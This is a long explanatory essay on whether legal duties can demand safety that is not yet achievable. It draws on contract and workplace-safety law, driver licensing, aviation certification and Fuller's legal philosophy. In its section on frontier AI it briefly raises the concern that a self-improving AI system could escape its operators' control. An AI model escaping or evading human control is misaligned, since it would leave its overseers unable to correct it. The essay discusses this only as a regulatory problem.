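# Whether legal duties can require safety that is not yet technically achievable

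## The question and the kinds of duty involved

Safety law mostly requires people to do things that somebody already knows how to do, such as fencing a mill blade. Sometimes, though, a statute or contract demands a level of safety that nobody yet knows how to reach, or to prove. If the person under the duty says they cannot comply, a court might excuse them, order the activity to stop, make them pay for any harm that follows, or conclude that the rule required only a serious effort. The outcome depends largely on the kind of duty the rule created and on which of several things the person means by "cannot".

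### Duties of result, duties of care and conditions of permission

A person breaks a duty of result (in French law, an *obligation de résultat*) whenever the required outcome is missing, however hard they tried. *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts* (Lando, 2004) explains that the person who owes the performance carries the risk of failing to bring the result about. Arguing that the result cannot be achieved is then a poor defence, because the person took on that risk.

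In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a contractor's liability for the foundations it had designed and installed at two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth. The contract told the contractor to follow an international design standard, J101, and also required that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of twenty years". One value in a J101 formula was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who relied on it greatly overestimated the strength of their foundations. The error was discovered only later. The foundations failed shortly after completion, and the remedial work cost €26.25 million. The court unanimously held the contractor liable for that cost, reasoning that a contractor who promises to meet a criterion generally takes the risk that the agreed design cannot meet it.

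The law firm Brodies notes that the court accepted that the contractor had used proper skill and care, kept to good industry practice and complied fully with the standard. CMS's *MT Højgaard* points out that the contract even contained a separate duty to use reasonable skill and care, yet the court still enforced a stricter promise in a technical schedule. The case supports only limited conclusions. Engineers could build foundations that last twenty years, and the fault lay in the accepted formula. The contractor had also chosen to sign, and it ultimately owed money. It is harder to say whether a legislature may impose an unachievable result on someone who never agreed to it.

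A duty of care requires the precautions that a reasonable person would take, and a person breaches it only by failing to take them. The French term is *obligation de moyens*, an obligation of means. The UNIDROIT Principles, which are model rules for international contracts, require the efforts of "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances", in the wording reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. Under this kind of duty, a person who objects that something cannot be done must still do as much as can be done.

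A duty to make an effort is more demanding than it may sound. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what a state owes when it sponsors a company that mines the deep seabed. The chamber decided that the state's "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules is, despite its wording, a duty of conduct rather than a duty of result. This means the state must "do the utmost" but does not have to guarantee the outcome. The chamber also quoted the International Law Commission's commentary on cross-border harm, under which a state that cannot prevent the harm entirely must still use its best efforts to minimise the risk. Precautions that were diligent at one time may stop being diligent as knowledge advances, and riskier activities call for stricter ones.

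The wording of a rule does not always settle which duty it creates, as the word "ensure" suggests. For contracts, UNIDROIT (2016) lists several relevant factors, including how the parties expressed the obligation, the price, and the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result. When nobody yet knows how to achieve the result, that risk is about as high as it can be. A tribunal therefore has a reason to read the promise as one of effort, unless the wording or the price strongly indicates otherwise.

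French employment law has moved in the same direction. According to a ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 52942*, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has recognised since April 2002 that employers owe their staff a safety duty of result. The law firm Soulier Avocats explained that courts would therefore presume an employer liable merely because a workplace risk had materialised and hurt someone. In November 2015, the court ruled on a pilot's claim against Air France. Soulier Avocats' *The new contours of employers' liability* interprets that decision and others around it to mean that an employer now fulfils the duty by proving that it took all the measures needed to prevent the risk. The duty is still called one of result, but in substance it is a demanding duty of care with the burden of proof on the employer.

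Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has described something similar in several European countries, where legislatures write duties in absolute terms and courts apply them flexibly. HSE wrote this in defence of Britain's more qualified wording, but the French cases fit the description. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) similarly called the distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result useful but "not necessarily an impermeable one", and added that neither type is automatically more onerous.

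A condition of permission differs from other duties in that it binds only those who choose to carry on an activity, so anyone can meet it by staying out. If the required safety cannot be achieved, the activity may not go ahead. The condition may demand either an outcome or care. Some British industries have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the design falls short, HSE may reject the case or prevent further work. A duty can also operate as a condition of permission without looking like one. In *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), reported by ICLR, complying with the rule on fencing dangerous machinery made a grindstone unusable.

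### Four meanings of "it cannot be made safe"

People who say something cannot be made safe may be making any of four claims, and an answer to one often does not answer the others.

People who call a level of safety unachievable may mean that it is physically impossible, so that no device could ever deliver it. Demands for zero risk are usually impossible in this sense, since every machine fails at some rate. A limit of one failure in ten million hours may be far beyond today's machines, but engineers may still reach it one day.

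More often the claim is that safety is not yet technically achievable, meaning that no existing method can provide it, though a future one might. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* distinguishes three legal tests, "absolute", "practicable" and "reasonably practicable", and the "practicable" test deals with this claim. In *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd*, a 1953 Court of Appeal case about dust and fumes at work, the employer argued that it had installed an extractor as soon as anyone had thought of one. The court held that the employer was not liable for the time before that, because a measure is practicable only once it is known, especially to experts, so that people in the industry can apply it. From that point the employer must adopt it, whatever the expense or inconvenience.

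Present knowledge can also affect a duty through the meaning of "safe". The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as reasonably practicable, and Mrs Baker, a textile worker with damaged hearing, sued under it. The Court of Appeal held that the Act was stricter than ordinary negligence law (summary held by the National Archives, 2011). The Supreme Court disagreed and judged safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. On that approach, a workplace may count as having been safe even if later science shows that it was harming people.

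The third claim is that a method exists but is too expensive. The British test is what is reasonably practicable, which the Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith called it "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE adds that a particular firm's ability to pay, or the viability of a particular project, does not count, so a firm cannot show that a precaution is unreasonable just by saying it cannot afford it.

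Lastly, a system may be safe although nobody can prove it. Its owner never breaks a law that penalises only actual harm, but never gets permission under a law that requires proof of safety first. The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard itself. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, the accused has to prove that doing more was not "practicable" or not "reasonably practicable", depending on which of these separate limits the duty sets. Uncertainty about what was possible therefore counts against the accused.

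### An example: parcel drones over a town

Suppose a firm wants to fly parcel drones over a town, but no one can yet keep them from falling. A legislature could write a safety rule in four ways.

| The rule | May the firm fly now? | What must the firm do? |
|---|---|---|
| **Order.** The firm shall deliver parcels by drone, and no drone shall fall. | Yes, and it has no choice. | Deliver, and answer for every drone that falls. |
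| **Ban until safe.** Nobody shall fly drones over the town until they can keep them from falling. | No. | Keep its drones away from the town until it has a method. |
| **Dated standard.** Five years from now, no drone over the town shall fall. | Yes, for five years. | Find a method by the date, or stop flying then. |
| **Practicable duty.** Anyone who flies drones shall reduce the risk of falls so far as is reasonably practicable. | Yes. | Take every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. |

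Only the order leaves the firm no lawful option, because the firm breaks the law whether it flies or stays on the ground. The impossibility maxim, the principle that the law does not compel anyone to do what cannot be done, is meant for this situation. The firm can comply with the ban by giving up its business. The dated standard is a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet and a deadline for meeting it. If there is still no method by year five, the dated standard becomes a ban unless the legislature moves the deadline.

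Under the practicable duty, some drones would still fall on the town. The firm might have to fit parachutes and route its flights along the river, but it could then lawfully carry on. HSE's guidance for its inspectors goes further. If a firm could not achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" without its proposed design, HSE could not reject that design so as to stop the undertaking, and would instead ask how to lower its risks. HSE expects such situations to be rare. A drone company would no doubt say that flying is the essence of its business, but a regulator could reply that the essence is delivering parcels, which vans can also do.

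All four versions are harder to defend if "no drone shall fall" means that no drone may ever fall, because preventing every fall is probably physically impossible. If it means that drones may fall no more often than a stated rate, the dated standard at least gives engineers a target they can work towards.

### Where people disagree

Each of the four rules corresponds roughly to a view about what law may ask.

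- On one view the law may not demand the impossible, so a duty that nobody can perform is invalid, or at least excuses those who fail to perform it. Its natural target is the order.
- Others hold that a dangerous activity must be done safely or not at all, and they would write the ban.
- A third group would write the dated standard, because they think the law should demand safety in order to bring it about.
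- Those who favour the practicable duty think that the law should stop at what people can do at a proportionate cost, and should tolerate the risk that is left.

Much of the disagreement comes from two questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can show that an activity is safe before it begins. If nobody can, a ban that lasts until the activity is shown to be safe may be permanent rather than a delay. The second is whether research into making the activity safe can itself be made safe enough to permit. If the firm can learn to keep its drones from falling only by flying them over the town, the ban also prevents it from learning how.

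### Why AI has revived the question

These problems are old in factories and mines, and they have returned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because developers say their methods for aligning models (getting them to act as their makers intend) and monitoring them are imperfect. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged companies to slow frontier development because of safety concerns. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and xAI, backed the proposal.

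California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. Developers can already meet duties of this sort, since they can publish a framework or report an incident today. But pressure for more is growing. In a letter to the US Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI, but left the content of those standards to the government. Developers could now meet a standard that required specified tests, but a standard that required a model never to escape its operators' control might be a duty of result that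 no present method can meet.

The two sides of the public argument also sometimes mean different things by "cannot". *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports both the alarm of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and critics' warnings that regulation could stifle innovation. The critics are concerned with what society would give up. Researchers who fear that a self-improving system could escape control are concerned with the limits of present methods, and perhaps also with the limits of what can be proved.

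## How driving tests and aviation certification require competence first

Anyone who wants to drive a car or build an airliner must first get a licence or certificate by satisfying an examiner that they, or their machine, are good enough. People rarely complain that these rules demand the impossible, because most applicants eventually pass. The rules therefore give a fair idea of what a competence-first requirement depends on, and of what is missing when the competence does not exist yet.

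### From learner to licensed driver

Britain licensed drivers for 32 years before it made them take a test. Under the Motor Car Act 1903, according to the British government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test* (2019), a licence only identified the driver, and people could buy one at a post office for five shillings. By 1931 there were 2.3 million motor vehicles in Great Britain, and more than 7,000 people died on the roads each year. Compulsory testing began on 1 June 1935, but only for people who had started driving since 1 April 1934. Around 246,000 candidates applied, and 63% passed.

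Governments have relaxed the driving test requirement when they needed the examiners elsewhere. Testing stopped during the Second World War, and in 1947 people with wartime provisional licences had a year to exchange them for full ones without a test. During the Suez Crisis of 1956–57, learners could drive unaccompanied while examiners helped administer petrol rationing.

In Britain, a learner driver first gets a provisional licence, according to the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers* (2026). From the age of 17, the learner may drive on public roads beside an approved instructor or another eligible driver. The learner then takes a theory test, which has included video clips of developing hazards since 2002. After passing it, the learner has two years to pass a practical test on the road. Britain sets no minimum number of hours of lessons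 or practice. In surveys, new drivers report an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 practising with family and friends.

A new driver is then on probation for two years. Anyone who collects six penalty points in that time loses the licence automatically, becomes a learner again and has to pass both tests a second time. Courts can also disqualify drivers of any age. After a conviction for dangerous driving, a court must order a longer and harder test before the person may drive again.

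The provisional licence matters most for the question of unachieved safety, because it lets people who cannot yet drive safely practise on real roads with someone beside them who can. But it needs a time limit. The Irish Times' *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (2026) describes a gap in Irish law that let learners keep driving untested until the government closed it, 13 years after first planning to. About 73,000 learners were on their third or a later permit, and 35,000 of them had booked and paid for a test before the deadline. Britain addressed a similar problem in 1962 by starting to require a test of anyone who had held more than seven provisional licences.

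### Whether staged licensing reduces crashes

Passing the test does not make someone a safe driver. Crash risk peaks immediately after licensing, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the plan for a randomised trial in Pennsylvania. *HazAPP*, the plan for another trial, reports that teenagers' crashes fall by 40% after 18 months of driving. In Britain, drivers aged 17 to 24 hold 6% of licences but were involved in 24% of fatal and serious collisions in 2024.

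Many legislatures have responded with graduated driver licensing, which adds a stage between learning and a full licence. In this stage, new drivers may drive alone but with restrictions, typically on driving at night or with young passengers. The main summary of the evidence is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review covers 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and its last search for studies was in 2009. The studies compared crashes before and after a scheme began, or between places with and without one.

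The results varied too much for the reviewers to pool them, but crashes fell everywhere. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% for all crashes (five studies, ranging from 8% to 27%) and 21% for crashes causing injury (five studies, ranging from 2% to 46%). These rates are per head of population, so they could have fallen because new drivers drove better or because fewer teenagers drove. Rates per licensed driver also generally fell, which suggests that the schemes did more than delay licences, but some of that fall could have come from licensed teenagers driving less because they weren't allowed out at night.

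A later meta-analysis, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, combined five studies and found a 19% reduction in road accidents (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). It rated the evidence as low quality because only two of the studies were randomised. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to countries where people start driving later. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) points out that most of the evidence comes from places that license drivers young and lift the restrictions at 18.

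It is less clear which part of a scheme reduces collisions. The Department for Transport reviewed six evaluations of minimum learning periods. Four found that collisions fell by between 5% and 33%, and two from California detected no effect. The department says these evaluations tested the learning period without other new restrictions on drivers, but it acknowledges in footnotes that Quebec introduced a zero alcohol limit at the same time, and that it could not tell what the Californian studies had measured. It also cites a 2013 comparison of US states, in which minimum learning periods were associated with a 7% fall in fatal collision rates among drivers aged 16 and 17, while minimum hours of supervised practice had no significant effect.

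Lessons alone have a weaker record. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one that covered nine studies of high-school driver education and found no compelling evidence that the courses reduced crashes. Some of these programmes were associated with more crashes among young people, because pupils got their licences sooner. In Britain, a government trial offered learners and new drivers five kinds of voluntary help, including a logbook app and a mentoring agreement. Only 3% to 16.5% took up the offer, and the researchers detected no effect on collisions.

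Governments are still adding stages to driver licensing. Northern Ireland launched the UK's first graduated scheme in October 2026 (Jervis, *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*). According to nidirect's *What Graduated Driver Licensing means for learner drivers*, the scheme requires six months of learning before the test, a logbook of completed training, and two years of restrictions afterwards.

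None of this research shows whether the driving test itself picks out safer drivers. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) come closer in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, which linked the licensing records of 136,643 people under 25 in Ohio to later police reports of crashes. Each failed road test before passing was associated with 8% more crashes in the first year, after adjustment for age, local income and education, and time spent as a learner. But among people who passed, the final score barely predicted crashes. The study cannot show how people who never passed would have driven, because they were not on the road.

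Ohio also allows a rough comparison of stricter and looser licensing. Applicants under 18 must complete 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of practice, and must hold a learner's permit for six months. Applicants aged 18 or over can skip all these requirements. In their first year, drivers licensed at 16 had about 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers, and those licensed at 18 had about 180. After adjustment, the gap shrank to 19%. Walshe and colleagues had no data on how far each group drove, and hardly any of the older drivers had taken the training, so the figures cannot separate the effect of training from those of age and driving less.

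### Pilots and aircraft

Pilots go through a longer version of the same process. In the United States, an instructor must sign a written endorsement before a student pilot first flies alone. Under the standard rules, a private licence requires at least 40 hours of flying, a knowledge test and a practical test with an examiner. Airline pilots normally need 1,500 hours and a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft they fly. Much of the training for these qualifications takes place in simulators, where a crew can practise handling an engine fire at take-off without endangering anyone. Airline pilots must keep passing checks throughout their careers, whereas a British car driver who commits no driving offences never has to take another test.

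The aircraft needs approval too. A type certificate is a regulator's approval of a design, and the manufacturer then builds each aircraft to match it. Under Part 21 of the US federal aviation regulations, available in the eCFR, anyone may apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An application for a new aircraft starts with little more than a three-view drawing and preliminary data. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* divides what follows into five phases and emphasizes early planning.

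Much of the early work goes into settling the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. These are generally the rules in force on the day of the application, so a manufacturer knows what to design for and usually does not have to meet rules adopted later. However, an application for a large airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the outset, and a manufacturer that overruns may have to meet newer rules.

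The manufacturer then has to show that the design complies. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, lists ways to do this, including analysis, simulations, flight tests, and ground tests for hazards such as metal fatigue and bird strikes. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, American inspectors check that the prototype has been built as designed before they authorise the official test flights. Until the design is certified, prototypes can fly under experimental certificates, which restrict how their makers may use them.

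At the end of the process, the manufacturer certifies in writing that it has complied, and the FAA makes its own findings. The FAA can accept a design that misses an airworthiness requirement if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design that meets every specific rule but is still dangerous. If the design passes, the manufacturer has a right to the certificate, and the FAA cannot withhold it because of general concerns about the safety of flying.

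Oversight continues after certification. Manufacturers must report certain failures, and if a fault turns up in service, the FAA can order every operator to inspect, modify or ground the aircraft.

### Designs that the rules did not foresee

When a manufacturer proposes a design feature that no existing requirement covers, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that particular design. Under the rule in the eCFR, these must establish "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". The FAA can therefore certify a new technology without first revising its general rules.

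Boeing's 787 shows both the use of special conditions and their limits. Boeing wanted to fit large lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn in ways that the existing rules for aircraft batteries did not address. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions requiring, among other things, that the design prevent an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later, another battery failure forced a crew in Japan to make an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the American fleet until Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft.

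The requirement was sensible, but the FAA had accepted a poor estimate of whether the battery met it. Special conditions also depend on a comparison with ordinary airliners, whose level of safety the public already accepts. A regulator would have no such level to match for an activity that nobody has ever carried out safely.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying of a suitable airport in case an engine failed. This ruled out direct routes across most oceans. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA began to approve flights farther from an airport, known as extended operations (ETOPS), for combinations of aircraft and engine with a good enough service record. The limit for these flights was 120 minutes from 1985 and 180 minutes from 1988.

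Current rules in the eCFR tie each distance to the rate at which engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months and across the world fleet.

| Approved flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once operators have made the required corrections | 20,000 hours, then 50,000 |
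| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

A simplified calculation shows why the limits tighten with distance. Suppose a twin-engine airliner is on a ten-hour flight, and each engine shuts down at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. The chance that either engine stops during the flight is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or one in 2,500. The chance that the other engine then stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or about one in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives a double failure on roughly one flight in 42 million. At a shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, the figure would be about one in 7 million.

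The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, but they do not always do so. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost all three engines for a time on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the same oil seals off each one. Approval for extended operations therefore covers an airline's maintenance as well as its engines, and the rules limit when one mechanic may do the same job on both engines during a single maintenance visit.

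Manufacturers must also investigate any shutdown that their design caused, and issue instructions to keep the fleet's shutdown rate below the limit. Permission therefore continues to depend on performance, unlike an ordinary driving licence. In 1995, however, Boeing's 777 entered service already approved for 180 minutes. Boeing had relied on intensive ground and flight tests, along with experience from earlier twin-engine aircraft, instead of waiting for the 777 to build its own service record. Regulators could accept tests in place of experience partly because they had by then watched twin-engine airliners cross oceans for a decade.

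### How certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX went through all of these steps and still had a fatal flaw. The FAA treated the plane as a major change to the previous generation of 737s, so the agency amended the existing type certificate instead of issuing a new one. Boeing applied in January 2012 and received approval in March 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

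In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On each flight that sensor gave a false reading, so it reacted to a danger that did not exist.

Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but without the false sensor reading that might trigger it. The crews on the accident flights therefore faced simultaneous alarms and conflicting speed and altitude readings that the test had left out. A congressional investigation later reported that one of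 Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

Outside review did not catch the mistake. The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf because it has too few engineers to examine every part. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail. The FAA points out that its experts tested the flight controls, including MCAS, in the air. But the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that although the FAA's test pilots had known about the change, key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training had not.

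Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features of an airliner until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. The Act also gives the FAA a say in which manufacturer employees may act for it, and penalises managers who put undue pressure on them. According to the FAA, these employees now have a clear way to speak freely with its certification officials. The reforms keep delegation but give the regulator a better chance of noticing when a test depends on a false assumption.

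### What licensing needs in order to work

Driving and aviation suggest four conditions for a workable licence. One is a test that the examiner and applicant agree on beforehand, such as the certification basis for an airliner or the published driving test for a learner. If nobody could say what counts as passing, approval would depend on an official's judgement on the day, and applicants would not know what to work on.

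The test also has to predict performance. Ohio's road test does this modestly, and the certification of the 737 MAX failed to do it on a critical point. Regulators usually find out how well a test predicts by following large numbers of people or machines after they pass, so much of the evidence for a test arrives only once it is in use. Some evidence cannot come from testing at all, because airliner designers aim to limit the worst failures to about one in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any programme of test flights to measure.

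Applicants also need a safe way to learn. A learner driver has a competent driver in the next seat, and a pilot has an instructor and a simulator. Twin-engine airliners could build up an operating record on routes within an hour of an airport before flying routes up to three hours from one.

A reasonable number of applicants must be able to pass a licensing test. The pass rate for the British driving test was 46% in 2009, but a learner who fails has no reason to think the standard is impossible to meet, because other people pass every day. Legislatures have in effect set the standard at a level ordinary people can reach with practice, and accepted that new drivers will still crash more often than experienced ones.

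When nobody can yet pass, this last condition is not met, but the rule may still be workable if the other three are. For example, a town might allow parcel drones once they fall no more often than a stated rate. If the firm could practise over empty farmland, it would lack only a method of meeting that standard, and the ban might end once it found one.

Often, though, the other conditions fail too. A test that nobody has passed has no record of predicting anything, which is one difficulty with proposals to license frontier AI. If nobody has learned to drive, no competent driver can sit beside the learner. Airlines avoided this problem with twin-engine aircraft because short routes were already safe enough to permit, and an engine's reliability on them was good evidence of its reliability on longer ones. If an activity has no such lower-risk version, and even the first trial exposes other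 people to the full danger, the regulator cannot safely collect the evidence needed for a licence.

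## The view that law may not demand the impossible

The simplest view is that a duty nobody can perform does not bind anyone. Lawyers have argued this for about 1,900 years. The principle is most convincing when a government punishes people for failing to do the impossible, but courts have applied it more narrowly than its wording suggests.

### From Roman contracts to the California Civil Code

The Roman jurist Celsus wrote *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, or "there is no obligation to do the impossible." Roman lawyers applied the maxim mainly to contracts, and mostly to things that nobody could do. In one textbook example, a promise to hand over a hippocentaur, half man and half horse, was void because no such creature exists. But a trader who promised an ordinary horse and then could not afford one still owed the horse, because other people could have kept that promise.

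English lawyers had a similar maxim, *lex non cogit ad impossibilia* (the law does not compel the impossible), which Edward Coke cited in his *Institutes* in 1628. California put it into its Civil Code in 1872 as "The law never requires impossibilities." Political writers also used the idea to criticise rulers. The Cambridge political theorist Annabel Brett, whose lectures are introduced in UCTV's *Can the Law Ask Too Much?*, traces to ancient Greece the belief that demanding the impossible is a form of tyranny.

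People could understandably call a law tyrannical if it demands the impossible. Suppose a government fines every farmer whose fields get no rain. Farmers cannot avoid the fine by working harder, so it does nothing to improve their farming. In a dry year they all break the law, and officials can choose to fine only those they dislike. A safety rule that nobody could meet might work in the same way, at least if people had no way to avoid being covered by it.

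### Fuller on laws that nobody can obey

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known modern version of the argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, which *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. They include keeping rules secret, making them retroactive and changing them too often. The sixth is making rules that "require conduct beyond the powers of the affected party". Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of these ways would not have a legal system at all.

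Fuller's reason was partly about respect. In a passage reproduced in Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*, he argued that anyone who governs by rules is committed to seeing each person as "a responsible agent" who can follow rules and answer for breaking them. Punishing people for not doing the impossible abandons that view of them. *An Unobeyable Law Is Not a Law* goes further, treating all eight failures as versions of the sixth. This is plausible for most of them because nobody can deliberately obey a secret rule, or obey two rules that contradict each other.

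Fuller admitted that no sharp line separates the impossible from the extremely difficult. He also discussed demands set too high on purpose. A good teacher may ask pupils for more than they can do, to stretch them, and can sincerely praise them for getting part of the way. If a legislator does the same and people fall short, officials must either punish them for something they could not help or overlook the breach, which teaches people not to take the law seriously.

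Strict liability in civil law requires people to pay for harm they cause even when they took all reasonable care. Fuller did not think this demands the impossible, even though no blasting company can guarantee that it will never damage a neighbour's house. He thought the rule puts a known charge on blasting, which a company can take into account when it decides whether to blast. He objected instead to strict liability in criminal law, where a court may convict someone who took due care and meant no harm, and considered this the most serious breach of the principle that law may not demand the impossible.

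According to Pomona College's course notes *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), Fuller's critic H. L. A. Hart thought that a rule is law if it meets the criteria a legal system uses to recognise its laws, such as passage by Congress and the president's signature. Those criteria do not concern what a rule requires people to do. A statute that demanded the impossible could therefore be foolish and cruel but still valid, and judges would need some further authority to set it aside. Courts have mostly acted as Hart's account would suggest.

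### "Ought implies can"

Philosophers have a matching principle, "ought implies can", which holds that nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do. They often trace it to Kant. People today usually start from the inability and conclude that there is no obligation, but Gardner (2013) points out in *Reasons and Abilities* that Kant mostly argued in the opposite direction, from what people ought to do to what they must be able to do.

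There are two main reasons for applying the principle to law. First, a rule is supposed to help people decide what to do, and a rule that nobody can follow cannot do that. Second, states enforce legal duties by force or the threat of it, and no threat can make people do the impossible. Punishing them would make them suffer without producing the conduct the rule was meant to secure.

When people cannot do the best thing, they often ought to do the next best. A drone firm that cannot prevent every fall, for instance, would have a duty to prevent as many as it can. Frances Howard-Snyder argues in *"Cannot" Implies "Not Ought"* (2006) that this is hard to explain unless people's inability to do the best removes their obligation to do it.

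Philosophers disagree about when a person must be able to act for an obligation to bind them. Peter Vranas, in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007), holds that a person has an obligation at a given time only if they have the ability and opportunity to meet it at that time. Howard-Snyder requires only that the person can bring the action about at some time. A driver who has been drinking all evening cannot drive safely at midnight, but at six o'clock could have ensured it by staying sober. A firm may be unable to stop its drones falling once they are in the air, but it could have kept them on the ground. On Howard-Snyder's version, inability is a poor defence for people who caused it themselves.

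Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, argues that the principle that "ought" implies "can" seems compelling but is false in many contexts, so philosophers cannot in general rely on it in their arguments.

### Wilmot-Smith and Kahn on impossible duties

Frederick Wilmot-Smith challenges the view that law may not demand the impossible in *Law, 'Ought', and 'Can'* (2023). He argues that a legal system is better if it allows some impossible duties, because a system that carefully removed them all would guide people less well.

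One of his examples is car insurance. An insurer often has to work out whether a driver took the care the law requires. If that duty depended on each driver's abilities, the insurer would have to establish what the driver was capable of at the moment of the crash, which is very hard. Asking what an ordinary driver would have done is much easier.

His other example is *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837. The defendant put a hayrick at the edge of his land, where it caught fire by itself and burned down his neighbour's property. He argued that he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Wilmot-Smith thinks this standard, too, is easier for a court to apply than one that varies with the defendant's intelligence.

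Samuel Kahn replies in *Legal Obligation and Ability* that Wilmot-Smith deals only with guidance and does not address the argument from coercion. Wilmot-Smith also considers only guidance to insurers and courts. A driver gets no guidance from a duty she cannot fulfil, and Kahn thinks this outweighs any convenience to the insurer. He also argues that the law could presume that a driver has normal abilities and let her prove otherwise, so insurers would not have to investigate everyone.

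The proposal about proof is Kahn's best point, because it shows that a court could take a person's abilities into account without examining them in every case. Its drawback is that whenever a defendant proved incapacity, the neighbour with the burned house would get nothing. Kahn also claims that judging one person in court is easier than working out what a reasonable person would do, which he thinks calls for large studies of the population. This is hard to accept, because judges and jurors have a lifetime's experience of ordinary prudence, while a defendant who stands to gain by seeming stupid is difficult to assess.

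The argument from coercion is weaker when the remedy is money. No court could have forced the owner of the hayrick to be cleverer, but it could make him pay damages. The argument is strongest against direct orders and prison sentences, and Fuller put the limit in roughly the same place.

Both examples are also doubtful cases of an impossible duty. As Kahn notes, the owner of the hayrick was physically able to move it. His neighbours had warned him repeatedly, and he answered that he would chance it. A driver with slow reactions may be unable to brake as quickly as others, but she can keep further back from the car in front. She can learn in advance from the general standard what other road users will expect, so Kahn exaggerates when he says that it gives her no guidance.

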